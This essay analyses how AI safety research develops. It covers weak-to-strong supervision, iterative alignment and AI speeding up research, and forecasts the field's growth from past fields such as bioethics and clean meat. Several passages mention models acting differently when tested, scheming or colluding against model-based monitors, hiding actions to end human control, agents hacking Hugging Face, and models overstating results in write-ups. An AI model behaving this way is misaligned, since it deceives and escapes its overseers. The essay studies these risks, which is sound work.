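Evidence is much harder to get about systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Such systems exist in mathematics but not yet in most areas of life. AI can now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and mathematicians can check proofs they could never have found themselves. Nobody has a similar way to check an AI's plan for running a company or a government over the next ten years.

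Researchers therefore use indirect tests. For example, they can have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, then measure how well the supervision worked using answers they already know. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising more capable systems had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. These experiments are quick, but they rely on researchers recognising wrong answers, which nobody could do in the situation the experiments are meant to imitate.

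Engineers who design nuclear waste stores also rely on indirect evidence, because they can't run a test for 10,000 years. They expose materials to harsh conditions for a few years and study natural deposits that have stayed in place for far longer. Unlike rock, though, a capable model might behave differently when it is being tested.

This could eventually spoil the fast tests too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* says developers have arguably already passed the point where people alone can supervise models reliably. Alignment has kept improving partly because developers can use models to monitor other models, which works because today's models show no very significant scheming or collusion. If that changed, researchers would still get a score every day, but they would find it hard to tell whether it measured alignment, since models are already quite aware of their situation.

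### Can people learn from every failure?

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that researchers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. A company releases a model, finds its flaws, and uses what it learned on the next, slightly stronger one. Many people in the 2010s thought that alignment had to succeed at the first attempt.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood Research, expects these steps to stay small because new models cost enormous sums, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been very smooth. He concludes that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people can fail at alignment many times, survive, and learn from their mistakes.

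The argument fits what has happened so far. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack was serious, but people noticed, called in investigators and could respond. We would expect many such incidents if Leike is right, but we would also expect them early on if he is wrong about what comes later.

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still act. What they learn must also apply to the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that problems become especially likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful. At that point they can do many more things, including hiding their actions. People can't learn from a deception they don't notice, or from a failure that ends human control.

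Smooth progress doesn't prevent a sudden change of this kind. A toddler grows a few millimetres a month, and one morning can reach the door handle. Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubts there will be time for enough rounds of trial and error before AI reaches human level.

More rounds of experiment may also mean more risk. If every new generation of models had a 1% chance of causing a disaster nobody could recover from, the total chance would be about 10% over ten generations and 26% over 30. Learning step by step reduces the danger only if researchers lower each generation's risk faster than the models' new abilities raise it.

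Leike accepts much of this. He says people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once models are superhuman. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of what people learn before then will still apply afterward, and no experiment on today's models can settle that.

Leike's argument is more useful for predicting the field's growth. Researchers who learn from visible failures can produce results, train newcomers and attract funders for years, whether or not their methods will work on much more capable systems.

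Good results can also persuade people to leave. Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A 5% chance of extinction is still an excellent reason to work on the problem, but funders and recruits may find it less urgent than a 50% chance. Fields like quantum computing don't have this problem, because encouraging results there make people more eager to join.

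### Do past calendar times still apply?

People did nearly all the research in the past fields, so a waiting time of 19 years meant 19 years of human work. AI now does some of the research. If it can do ten years of human work in one year, waiting times in AI safety may be far shorter than they were in those fields.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that an old base rate can stop working. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous of these problems.

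A forecaster using the outside view would have missed this completely. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied the Kaplan-Meier method, which Snodin used for research fields, to conjectures listed on Wikipedia. Notable conjectures turned out to have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, the number of problems out of 100 that people resolve in six months should be

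100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35

The actual number was about 90 times as high. The two lists of problems differ, but that can't explain much of the gap, because the half-life implies about 21 solutions from 1992 to 2025, and djbinder's count for that period is also below 32. The old rate fit those decades reasonably well, then stopped fitting within a few months.

However, AI has not sped up all of mathematics by a factor of 90. dynomight (2026) reports in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI can often do in minutes what once took hours, but estimates a productivity gain of only around 50%. Mathematicians also have to think of theorems worth proving, write things down and reorganise them until they are clear, and AI is still bad at some of these steps.

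Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, a wait that used to take T years now takes

T × (1 − f + f/s)

Even if AI made part of dynomight's work instantaneous, a gain of 50% would mean that this part had been only a third of the total. The table applies the rule to the median wait of 19 years in Snodin and Kinniment's data, assuming that AI makes part of the work ten times as fast:

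| Share of the wait that AI speeds up tenfold | New wait |
|---|---|
| None | 19 years |
| One third | 13.3 years |
| Half | 10.5 years |
| Nine tenths | 3.6 years |

The share matters more than the speed. If AI did half of the work instantly, the wait would still be 9.5 years.

Learning from experiment may account for quite a small share of the time a field takes to become self-sustaining. Clean meat had to wait for investors, bioethics for the body that accredits hospitals, and quantum computing for a government to decide that it mattered. AI can write grant proposals and run experiments, but universities still take years to create permanent posts. The time past fields took to become self-sustaining is therefore still a reasonable guide for AI safety, though probably somewhat too long. Past timelines are a much worse guide to how quickly researchers will produce results.

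### How much faster is AI research itself?

AI safety uses many of the same skills as other AI research, so the frontier labs' own experience should be more relevant than mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

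Both rates are rising fast, but the agents still fail at more than half of these tasks. An agent with a 46% chance of success at each task would complete a project of five consecutive tasks without help only about 2% of the time. People can step in after a failure, which is one reason they remain central to the work. The agents are also expensive for the heaviest users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of them spend up to $23,000 a day on agents.

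Google DeepMind found less effect on its overall progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements may be consistent if the effect is recent or hard to see in the internal measure, but they are of little use for forecasting.

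In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea by asking two of them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method. The test covered only one task, and because models are improving quickly, it is better evidence about mid-2026 than about 2028.

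The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it had a measured gain to compare with the write-ups. It would be much harder to catch a model overstating how well it had explained another model's internals.

### Is safety research easy to check?

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI may automate much of AI research, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

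Mathematics is about as verifiable as research gets. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, after it had given a model about 4,000 problems. Of these results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. In psychology, by contrast, mistaken findings stayed in textbooks for decades.

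Checking also takes little effort in mathematics, so a model can easily try an idea, find the mistake and try again. Epoch AI's task had a clear score too, but testing each new idea required a training run. Work that is easy to check can still be difficult for AI. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, even though engineers can test such code.

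Lean can't check whether the formal statement of a problem matches what mathematicians meant by it. For most famous problems this is a small step. The Lean statement of OpenAI's main result on the Riemann zeta function is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

In AI safety, the same step is usually the hardest. A monitor that catches planted bad behaviour may still miss bad behaviour that wasn't planted, and an explanation that predicts a model's answers may still leave out something important. Even in red-teaming, where researchers agree most about what counts as success, failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

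Safety research is therefore mostly open-ended, although it includes many checkable tasks. Researchers write code, run experiments and compare scores, and AI can do more of this every month. They must also decide what a score is evidence for, which is harder to delegate to AI because nobody can easily tell whether it has decided well.

AI will probably affect the outcomes differently. The number of papers could grow very quickly, because one researcher with several agents can run far more experiments than before. Funders could choose to pay for computing power instead of salaries, which would slow the growth in headcount. Newcomers may also find it harder to prove themselves, because a completed experiment is weaker evidence of a person's ability when an agent could have done most of it.

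Whether the field solves its problem in time depends partly on how much AI speeds up the development of stronger models. If AI doubled the pace of both that development and safety research, safety researchers would need half as many years but would also have only half as many. AI could also speed up capabilities work more than safety work, because some capabilities work has clearer measures of success. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes two posts that OpenAI published on 6 September 2026. One reported that its research organisation now used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. In the other, the company's chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

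## Which past fields remain when the features are applied together?

No past field in the two main studies matches today's AI safety on all five of the features discussed so far. To see which fields come close, we can turn each feature into a yes-or-no question about a field's tenth year:

- **Deliberately built:** Was someone paying for work meant to create or enlarge the field?
- **Funded by a few:** Did two or three funders provide most of the money?
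- **Pre-paradigmatic:** Did people in the field lack agreed problems, methods and standards of success?
- **Dependent on industry:** Did outsiders need a company's permission to study what the field was about?
- **Fast feedback:** Could a typical experiment give a clear answer within a few months?

The table applies these questions to eight fields from the studies by Muehlhauser and by Snodin and Kinniment. All the scores are judgements, and a question mark means a reasonable person could give the opposite answer.

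| Field and year scored | Deliberately built | Funded by a few | Pre-paradigmatic | Dependent on industry | Fast feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics, 1975 | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No? | No |
| Law and economics, 1955 | Yes? | Yes | No | No | No? |
| Molecular nanotechnology, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Farm animal advocacy, 1974 | Yes | No | No? | Yes? | No? |
| Clean meat, 1960 | No? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
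| Clean meat, 2005 | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Yes? |
| DNA nanotechnology, 1992 | No | Yes? | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic circuits, 1999 | Yes? | Yes? | No | No | Yes |
| Quantum computing, 1990 | No | No | Yes? | No | No |

Some of the starting years are rough. Genetic circuits is scored early because the field was established by its fifth year. Clean meat has two rows because it changed so much during its 63-year wait. *Clean Meat*, Kinniment's working notes on the field's history, describes how Willem van Eelen tinkered with growing muscle from the 1950s while practising as a doctor, but never worked on it full time. Jason Matheny began building the field more than 50 years after it started. In 2004 he founded New Harvest, a nonprofit to fund public research on clean meat. He helped persuade the Dutch government to provide €2 million, then invited tissue engineers to write a roadmap because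 the field had so little academic literature.

### Reasons for the doubtful scores

Fifteen of the 45 scores have a question mark, and four of these are for deliberate building. Foundations set up the first bioethics centres on purpose, but scandals and new treatments created much of the demand, and Muehlhauser thinks the funders "got lucky" with the size of the effect. In law and economics, Friedrich Hayek arranged for a conservative fund to bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to Chicago, but Henry Manne's seminars, the clearest case of field-building, came later. DARPA, the American military's research agency, supported work on genetic circuits from 1997, though it may have wanted the technology more than the field. Van Eelen pitched clean meat to scientists and investors for years, but he doesn't seem to have organised anything.

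American government programmes paid for much of the early work on genetic circuits, so whether that field had few funders depends on whether we count those programmes as one source or several. DNA nanotechnology probably had few funders, because it depended heavily on Ned Seeman's laboratory. Clean meat is easier to judge, since GiveWell's *Animal product alternatives* estimates that governments and philanthropists gave it less than $6 million in 15 years.

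Advocacy fields are especially hard to score on whether they had a paradigm. In the 1960s, a British government commission had given farm animal advocates a shared standard, the "five freedoms" that every animal should have, such as freedom from hunger. But the standard covered how to treat animals, not how to campaign. Bioethicists in 1975 had no standard textbook, but many shared a training in theology or philosophy. Quantum computing had borrowed the methods of physics but did not yet have a problem that made a quantum computer worth building. Clean meat in 2005 could use the methods of tissue engineering, although nobody had shown that they would work cheaply on a large scale.

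Farm animal advocacy is the only field with a "yes" for dependence on industry, because farmers own the buildings and can keep people out. Even so, advocates may not have needed permission, since some filmed secretly. Bioethicists needed hospitals and doctors to tell them about cases, but hospitals aren't quite an industry in the relevant sense.

The last three doubts are about feedback. A law review could accept an article on law and economics within days, but that showed only that the editors liked it. Campaigns for farm animals usually took years, though some later ones were much quicker. After a 1996 survey of American slaughterhouses, fast food companies adopted stricter standards for stunning animals, and most slaughterhouses complied within about a year. Clean meat researchers in 2005 could see fairly quickly whether cells grew, but not whether people would eat the meat.

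### AI safety in 2010, 2018 and 2026

AI safety has changed enough to need three scores:

| Year | Deliberately built | Funded by a few | Pre-paradigmatic | Dependent on industry | Fast feedback | Closest fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Bioethics and molecular nanotechnology (5 matches each) |
| 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Bioethics, molecular nanotechnology, genetic circuits and clean meat in 2005 (4 each) |
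| 2026 | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes | Genetic circuits and clean meat in 2005 (4 each) |

In 2010 a few small institutes wrote mostly about systems nobody had built. They could run hardly any experiments and needed little that companies had. By 2018 researchers were testing ideas on simulated robots and video games. They could do most of this on their own computers, so companies still had little control over outsiders. The "yes" for fast feedback is doubtful because so few people ran such experiments.

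By 2026 most safety papers studied current models. Researchers agree on many of the problems in this work and can often get results within days, but they need AI companies' permission to study the best models before release. AI safety is rated "no" for pre-paradigmatic, which fits this work but not the theory of aligning superintelligence. The "yes" rating for concentrated funding fits the field's independent organisations better than its conference papers.

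AI safety's feedback changed first, followed by its paradigm and its dependence on industry. A forecaster in 2010 would have found two past fields that matched it on every feature, bioethics and molecular nanotechnology. Bioethicists took over medical ethics in American hospitals, while Drexler's field of nanotechnology never became self-sustaining. These features therefore don't distinguish a field that succeeded from one that disappointed, and something not in the table must explain the difference. One possible explanation is that doctors had left medical ethics to others, whereas chemists were still working on the chemistry that nanotechnology involved.

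The closest fields in 2026 are more encouraging, but which fields are closest depends on the doubtful scores. Someone who wanted a particular comparison could get it by changing one score. If we decide that AI safety no longer depends on a few funders, the closest field is farm animal advocacy, with four matches. If we instead call AI safety pre-paradigmatic, four fields tie at three matches each: bioethics, molecular nanotechnology, genetic circuits and clean meat in 2005.

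### The cost of a strict match

Five yes-or-no features have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Snodin and Kinniment studied ten fields, and Muehlhauser described eight, counting law and economics as part of the conservative legal movement. Molecular nanotechnology (called atomically precise manufacturing in one study) appears in both, so there are 17 distinct fields. Even if each field had a different combination, 15 combinations would have no field.

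The real number is almost certainly higher. If the 17 fields fell into the 32 combinations at random, the chance that any particular combination was empty would be

(31/32)¹⁷ ≈ 0.58

We should therefore expect about 19 combinations to be empty. The eight fields in the table occupy only seven combinations. We would need 320 fields to average ten per combination, and even then the success rates would be imprecise.

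The next table shows which past fields remain as we require them to match AI safety in 2026 on more features, added one at a time. It uses the 1960 row for clean meat.

| Requirement | Fields left |
|---|---|
| None | All eight |
| Deliberately built | Bioethics, law and economics, molecular nanotechnology, farm animal advocacy, genetic circuits |
| Also funded by a few | Bioethics, law and economics, molecular nanotechnology, genetic circuits |
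| Also has a paradigm | Law and economics, genetic circuits |
| Also has fast feedback | Genetic circuits |
| Also dependent on industry | None |

A strict match with AI safety in 2010 would leave two fields, only one of which became self-sustaining. The base rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 91%, which is hardly better than having no reference class.

No past field remains once dependence on industry is also required, partly because of which cases were chosen. In their *Overview* of how they collected the data, Snodin and Kinniment say they also gathered information on reusable spaceflight but left it out because most of its development happened outside academia. That was reasonable for a study of academic fields, but it removed one of the few cases in which private companies owned much of the important equipment.

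Cryonics, another of the 17 fields, briefly had trouble with access. Muehlhauser cites a cryonicist's history, which he warns may be biased, in which cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels and the cryonicists then built their own. Safety researchers can't do the same, because training a frontier model costs far more than building a storage vessel.

### Weighting the fields instead

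We can avoid an empty class by keeping every field and giving more weight to those that match AI safety on more features. The forecast is then a weighted average:

forecast = sum of (matches × years to become self-sustaining) ÷ sum of matches

The example needs a waiting time for each field. Snodin links only three of his eight waiting times to particular fields: genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology and clean meat. Quantum computing took 16, 17 or 26 years, but he doesn't say which. We use 16, which would fit a start in about 1980, but that choice is invented. Neither study gives comparable times for bioethics, law and economics or farm animal advocacy, so the example leaves them out.

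| Field | Years | Matches with AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic circuits | 5 | 4 |
| DNA nanotechnology | 19 | 3 |
| Clean meat, as in 1960 | 63 | 1 |
| Quantum computing | 16 (invented) | 0 |

The forecast is

(4 × 5 + 3 × 19 + 1 × 63 + 0 × 16) ÷ 8 = 17.5 years

Quantum computing doesn't affect this figure because it matches AI safety on none of the five features. It does affect the forecast from the 2010 scores, which is 29 years but would be 32 if quantum computing took 26 years instead of 16.

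So far, every feature has counted equally. The forecast changes if we think one of them is more important and let a match on it count three times:

| Feature that counts three times | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 years |
| Deliberately built | 15.0 years |
| Funded by a few | 22.4 years |
| Pre-paradigmatic | 15.7 years |
| Dependent on industry | 17.5 years |
| Fast feedback | 15.7 years |

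Changing one weight moves the forecast by up to five years. But the weight on industry has no effect, because none of the four fields shares that feature with AI safety. The forecast would stay at 17.5 years even if we thought industry was the most important feature of AI safety and counted it a thousand times.

How we treat clean meat affects the forecast more than any of the weights. If we use its 2005 scores and keep the 63 years, it has four matches and the forecast rises to 30 years. If we use the same scores but instead count from 2004, when Matheny founded New Harvest, it took nine years and the forecast falls to 10.

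The example also leaves out molecular nanotechnology, which matches AI safety in 2026 on two features but has no waiting time because it never became self-sustaining. About 45 years have passed since Drexler's first technical paper. Using 45 years as the waiting time raises the forecast from 17.5 years to 23, which is a minimum because any actual waiting time would be longer.

### Counting the same thing twice

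Adding up matches assumes that each feature provides separate information, but deliberate building and concentrated funding often overlap. People who set out to create a field usually need a patron, and most patrons who pay for the bulk of a new field have a plan for it. In the first table, four of the five deliberately built fields also depended on a few funders, if we take clean meat as it was in 1960. DARPA's support for genetic circuits helps explain that field's "yes" in both columns, so one government agency's decision contributed to two of its four matches with AI safety.

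If two features always agreed, including both would be the same as counting one twice. A simple correction is to give each half weight. Doing this for deliberate building and concentrated funding lowers the forecast from 17.5 years to 15.7.

The paradigm and feedback features overlap more. Among the four fields with waiting times, the two with a paradigm also had fast feedback and the two without one had slow feedback, so tripling the weight of either feature gives the same forecast. Giving each feature half weight raises the forecast to 19.3 years, whereas correcting for the other overlap lowers it.

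If one feature causes another, we might prefer to keep the cause and drop the effect. Snodin tried something similar with his 29 factors. He found that funding that tolerates failure tended to appear at about the same time as designs, prototypes and practical work, and checked whether the funding usually came first, but the order varied from field to field. With more cases, a statistical model could estimate how much each feature adds once we know the others, but four waiting times are far too few.

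### Does scoring similarity improve forecasts?

Most people who use analogies to forecast do so informally. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined method. Experts listed past cases that resembled the one they had to forecast, rated how similar each was, and matched each past outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. For each expert's forecast, an administrator then used the outcome matched to the case that expert had rated most similar.

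The experts had to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Without help, they were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate didn't improve accuracy.

This is fairly good evidence that the whole procedure beats unaided judgement. It is weaker evidence that the scoring itself helps, because much of the gain might have come just from making people think of past cases. The experts behind the 60% figure also differed from the others in experience, so they might have forecast better with any method.

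In a later test, structured analogies had a smaller benefit, improving accuracy by an average of 5.1% compared with unaided judgement. The test, reported in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015), covered the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics, for which there is little historical data.

Forecasting a field's growth also differs from the task in the 2007 experiment, where experts chose among a few possible decisions. A waiting time could be almost any number of years. If we used only the top-rated analogy for AI safety in 2026, we might choose genetic circuits and forecast that the field would take five years to become self-sustaining. Counting from 2005, that would have been 2010, when AI safety was still a few small institutes.

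We can test the scoring more directly by leaving out each of the four fields in turn and forecasting its time from the other three:

| Field left out | Actual time | Forecast weighted by matches | Plain average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic circuits | 5 years | 31 years | 33 years |
| DNA nanotechnology | 19 years | 27 years | 28 years |
| Clean meat, as in 1960 | 63 years | 15 years | 13 years |
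| Quantum computing | 16 years (invented) | 42 years | 29 years |

The weighted forecasts miss by 27 years on average, and the plain averages by 25. Weighting helps slightly with three of the fields but makes the forecast for quantum computing much worse, because clean meat in 1960 is its closest match. Four fields are too few to show that scoring is useless, but they give us no reason to trust the 17.5-year figure more than the unscored median of 19 years for all ten of Snodin and Kinniment's fields.

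Scoring may still help make disagreements precise. Two people who disagree about whether AI safety resembles bioethics can compare their tables and find that they differ on, say, whether the field has a paradigm. They should fill in the tables before looking at the waiting times, or they may score the fields they like as more similar.

### Different features for different outcomes

A feature that affects how many people join a field may have little bearing on whether they will ever agree. The next table therefore ranks the features separately for headcount, self-sustaining status and maturity (reaching Kuhn's normal science), with 1 as the most important. These rankings are also judgements.

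| Feature | Headcount | Self-sustaining status | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by a few | 1 | Part of the definition | 3 |
| Fast feedback | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dependent on industry | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Deliberately built | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pre-paradigmatic | 5 | Part of the definition | Part of the definition |

Funding matters most for headcount because most people need a salary, and a few large funders can create jobs before a field has many results, as they did in bioethics. Fast feedback helps newcomers prove themselves, and companies can either hire researchers or shut them out. A paradigm matters least because AI safety kept adding staff while its researchers still disagreed about the basic problem.

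Concentrated funding and the lack of a paradigm are not ranked for self-sustaining status because they are part of its definition. Of the other three features, fast feedback has the best support because of the early prototypes in Snodin and Kinniment's established fields.

Deliberate building ranks higher here than for headcount because builders can create demand that lasts after their money is gone. The Hartford Foundation, for example, worked with its grantees to get questions about geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools their own reason to teach the subject. But a field can manage without a builder, as quantum computing and DNA nanotechnology did. Industry comes last of the three mainly because we have little evidence about it.

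Fast feedback again matters most for maturity, since researchers who can test a claim have less to argue about. Access matters second most because researchers also need to repeat one another's experiments. A few funders can push a field towards common problems by choosing what to fund, as the Rockefeller Foundation may have done in molecular biology. Workshops and fellowships bring researchers together but don't ensure that they agree.

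If we use only the top two features for each outcome, the best comparisons for AI safety in 2026 also depend on the outcome. For headcount, they are genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology and clean meat after 2004, all of which had few funders and fast feedback. For self-sustaining status, only genetic circuits and clean meat after 2004 remain, because nobody set out to build DNA nanotechnology. For maturity, none of the eight fields had both fast feedback and a dependence on industry. Social media research and parts of computer security come closer, but neither study included them, so before using them we would have to work out when, if ever, each reached normal science.

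## How do optimists and pessimists choose their comparisons?

People who argue about AI in public often choose a past case that fits the view they already have of how things will go, and rarely score past fields on a list of features. Pessimists bring up alchemists and Chernobyl, while optimists bring up aeroplanes and electricity.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky described the problem in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), a post about the belief that self-improving AI will suddenly transform the world. A LessWrong user called taw had compared that belief to past prophecies of a new world, good or evil. By taw's count, none of those prophecies had come true, so this one presumably wouldn't either. The economist Robin Hanson compared the predicted change to past jumps in growth. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers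 every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated to another jump, after which the economy would double every one or two weeks.

Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange reference class tennis. He proposed a class of his own, made up of the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Both times, anyone who had expected things to carry on as before would have been badly wrong. But he preferred not to argue this way, because whatever happened with AI, someone could say afterwards that it had obviously belonged in their class.

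Hanson replied that he had never meant one projection to end the discussion. He wanted people to compare the track records of the concepts behind each class, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". The suggestion is good, but a track record needs many cases, and Hanson had only a handful of jumps in more than 500 million years.

People still argue over which comparisons to use. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* compared the book's argument with an "outside view" that groups AI with the internet, nuclear energy and biotechnology. A commenter objected that this "outside view" was just an analogy with a better name. The reviewer agreed that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the review.

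### How much work is a steam engine?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard it might be to make AI safe. Its labels, from easiest to hardest, are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP and impossible. P vs NP is the computer science question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

*How hard a problem is alignment* turns these labels into amounts of work. A person-year is one person working full time for a year.

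| Work | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| All rocketry up to and including Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| AI safety so far | 2001–2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

The post then finds the year by which each earlier effort had taken as much work as AI safety has so far. At the middle estimate of 10,000 person-years, steam-engine safety reached that point between 1880 and 1890, when it was close to finished. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when Wernher von Braun's team in New Mexico had test-fired most of its captured German V-2s and was designing a better version. In the post's view, AI safety is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point and somewhat more advanced than rocketry was, which puts its difficulty between that of steam engines and Apollo. The post's guess is that about 10% of the work is done, or perhaps 20%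 if we ignore the routine parts.

The person-year estimates came from language models, and they differed. ChatGPT once put AI safety at 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while one of Claude's estimates was 5,300 to 8,700, and the post found no clear reason for the difference. It used the lowest minimum and the highest maximum as its range, which reflects the disagreement but makes the top figure more than seven times the bottom one.

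We can roughly check the AI safety figure without a model. If a field has grown by 25% a year for a long time, its total work to date is about five times its latest year's work. McAleese's count of 1,100 full-time equivalents for 2025 would therefore imply about 5,500 person-years. This is within the range, and his count leaves out many people.

The steam figure is less reliable. About two thirds of it is boiler inspectors' work, which the model estimated at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. But the model's notes list 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if those numbers held throughout. The total for steam would then be about 25,000 to 77,000 person-years, and AI safety's 10,000 would be 13% to 40% of it. Someone who thinks AI safety is 10% or 20% done could then reasonably call it about as hard as steam.

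If we instead leave out the inspectors, because AI safety has hardly any equivalent yet, the total for steam falls to between 2,600 and 9,500. AI safety has already used more work than that and clearly isn't finished, so it must be harder than steam safety was. The plausibility of the steam comparison can therefore depend on whether we include one row of a language model's table.

### Safety work or all the work?

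The steam figure counts only work on safety, but the Apollo figure counts everything, including the people who designed and built the rockets. The post acknowledges this, explaining that safety is hard to separate from the rest of rocketry and that counting only safety work makes steam more comparable to AI safety. That is true of steam, but Apollo is still measured differently from both.

By the post's figures, Apollo took at least 110 times as much work as steam-engine safety. Nobody seems to know what share of Apollo's work was for safety. If it was 5%, the safety work came to 165,000 to 185,000 person-years, or roughly 5 to 12 times the figure for steam. We could instead count all the work on steam engines. If an average of 20,000 people designed and built them during the 19th century, that alone would be 2 million person-years, and the labels for Apollo and steam would be almost at the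 same point on the scale.

The choice between all of Apollo and only its safety work affects the post's main conclusion. If 10,000 person-years are 10% to 20% of the work needed for AI safety, the total is 50,000 to 100,000. This is far less than all of Apollo took, so AI safety looks much easier. But if safety was 2% of the work on Apollo, it took 66,000 to 74,000 person-years, and AI safety looks just as hard as Apollo's safety work.

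It also affects when we might expect the work to be finished. In the next table, the total starts at 10,000 person-years in 2026 and grows by 20% a year, about the rate the post uses.

| If AI safety needs as much work as | Person-years | Year it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 2028–2032 |
| The post's guess of 10–20% done implies | 50,000–100,000 | 2035–2039 |
| Apollo's safety work, at an invented 5% | 165,000–185,000 | 2041–2042 |
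| All rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 2058 |

The last row would require more than half a million people to be working on AI safety at once by 2058, so it is better evidence that growth would slow than that the job would be finished that year. The amount of work in a person-year also varies, since a safety researcher in 2026 has AI agents and a boiler inspector in 1870 had no computer.

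P vs NP is a more frightening comparison than Apollo because few people can contribute to it, and hiring more wouldn't obviously help. The amount of work is not the main reason, since the post's rough guess is that the problem might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, which overlaps with the range for steam. Alignment would be like P vs NP if it depended on a rare idea that most current research doesn't bring any closer. The post argues that this is unlikely because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions one at a time. That is reasonable to expect for today's models, but extending it to superintelligence partly assumes that the problem will be similar.

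### The pessimists' comparisons

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment research to alchemy. On their book's website, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* asks us to imagine alchemists in the year 1100 with six plans for turning lead into gold. Someone who gave each plan an independent 20% chance would have put the chance of at least one working at 74%. But none could have worked, because every alchemist misunderstood what metals are. The best defence of the comparison is that the frontier labs' plans for superintelligence could all fail for the same reason, however many there are.

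But people in immature fields sometimes find things that work. The website is right that doctors who believed in the four humours had no hope of treating rabies. But Louis Pasteur had a working rabies vaccine in 1885, before anyone knew what a virus was. James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cures scurvy, long before anyone had heard of vitamin C. Both men could try a treatment and see whether patients recovered. So the comparison depends on whether safety researchers can test their methods on something enough like a superintelligence.

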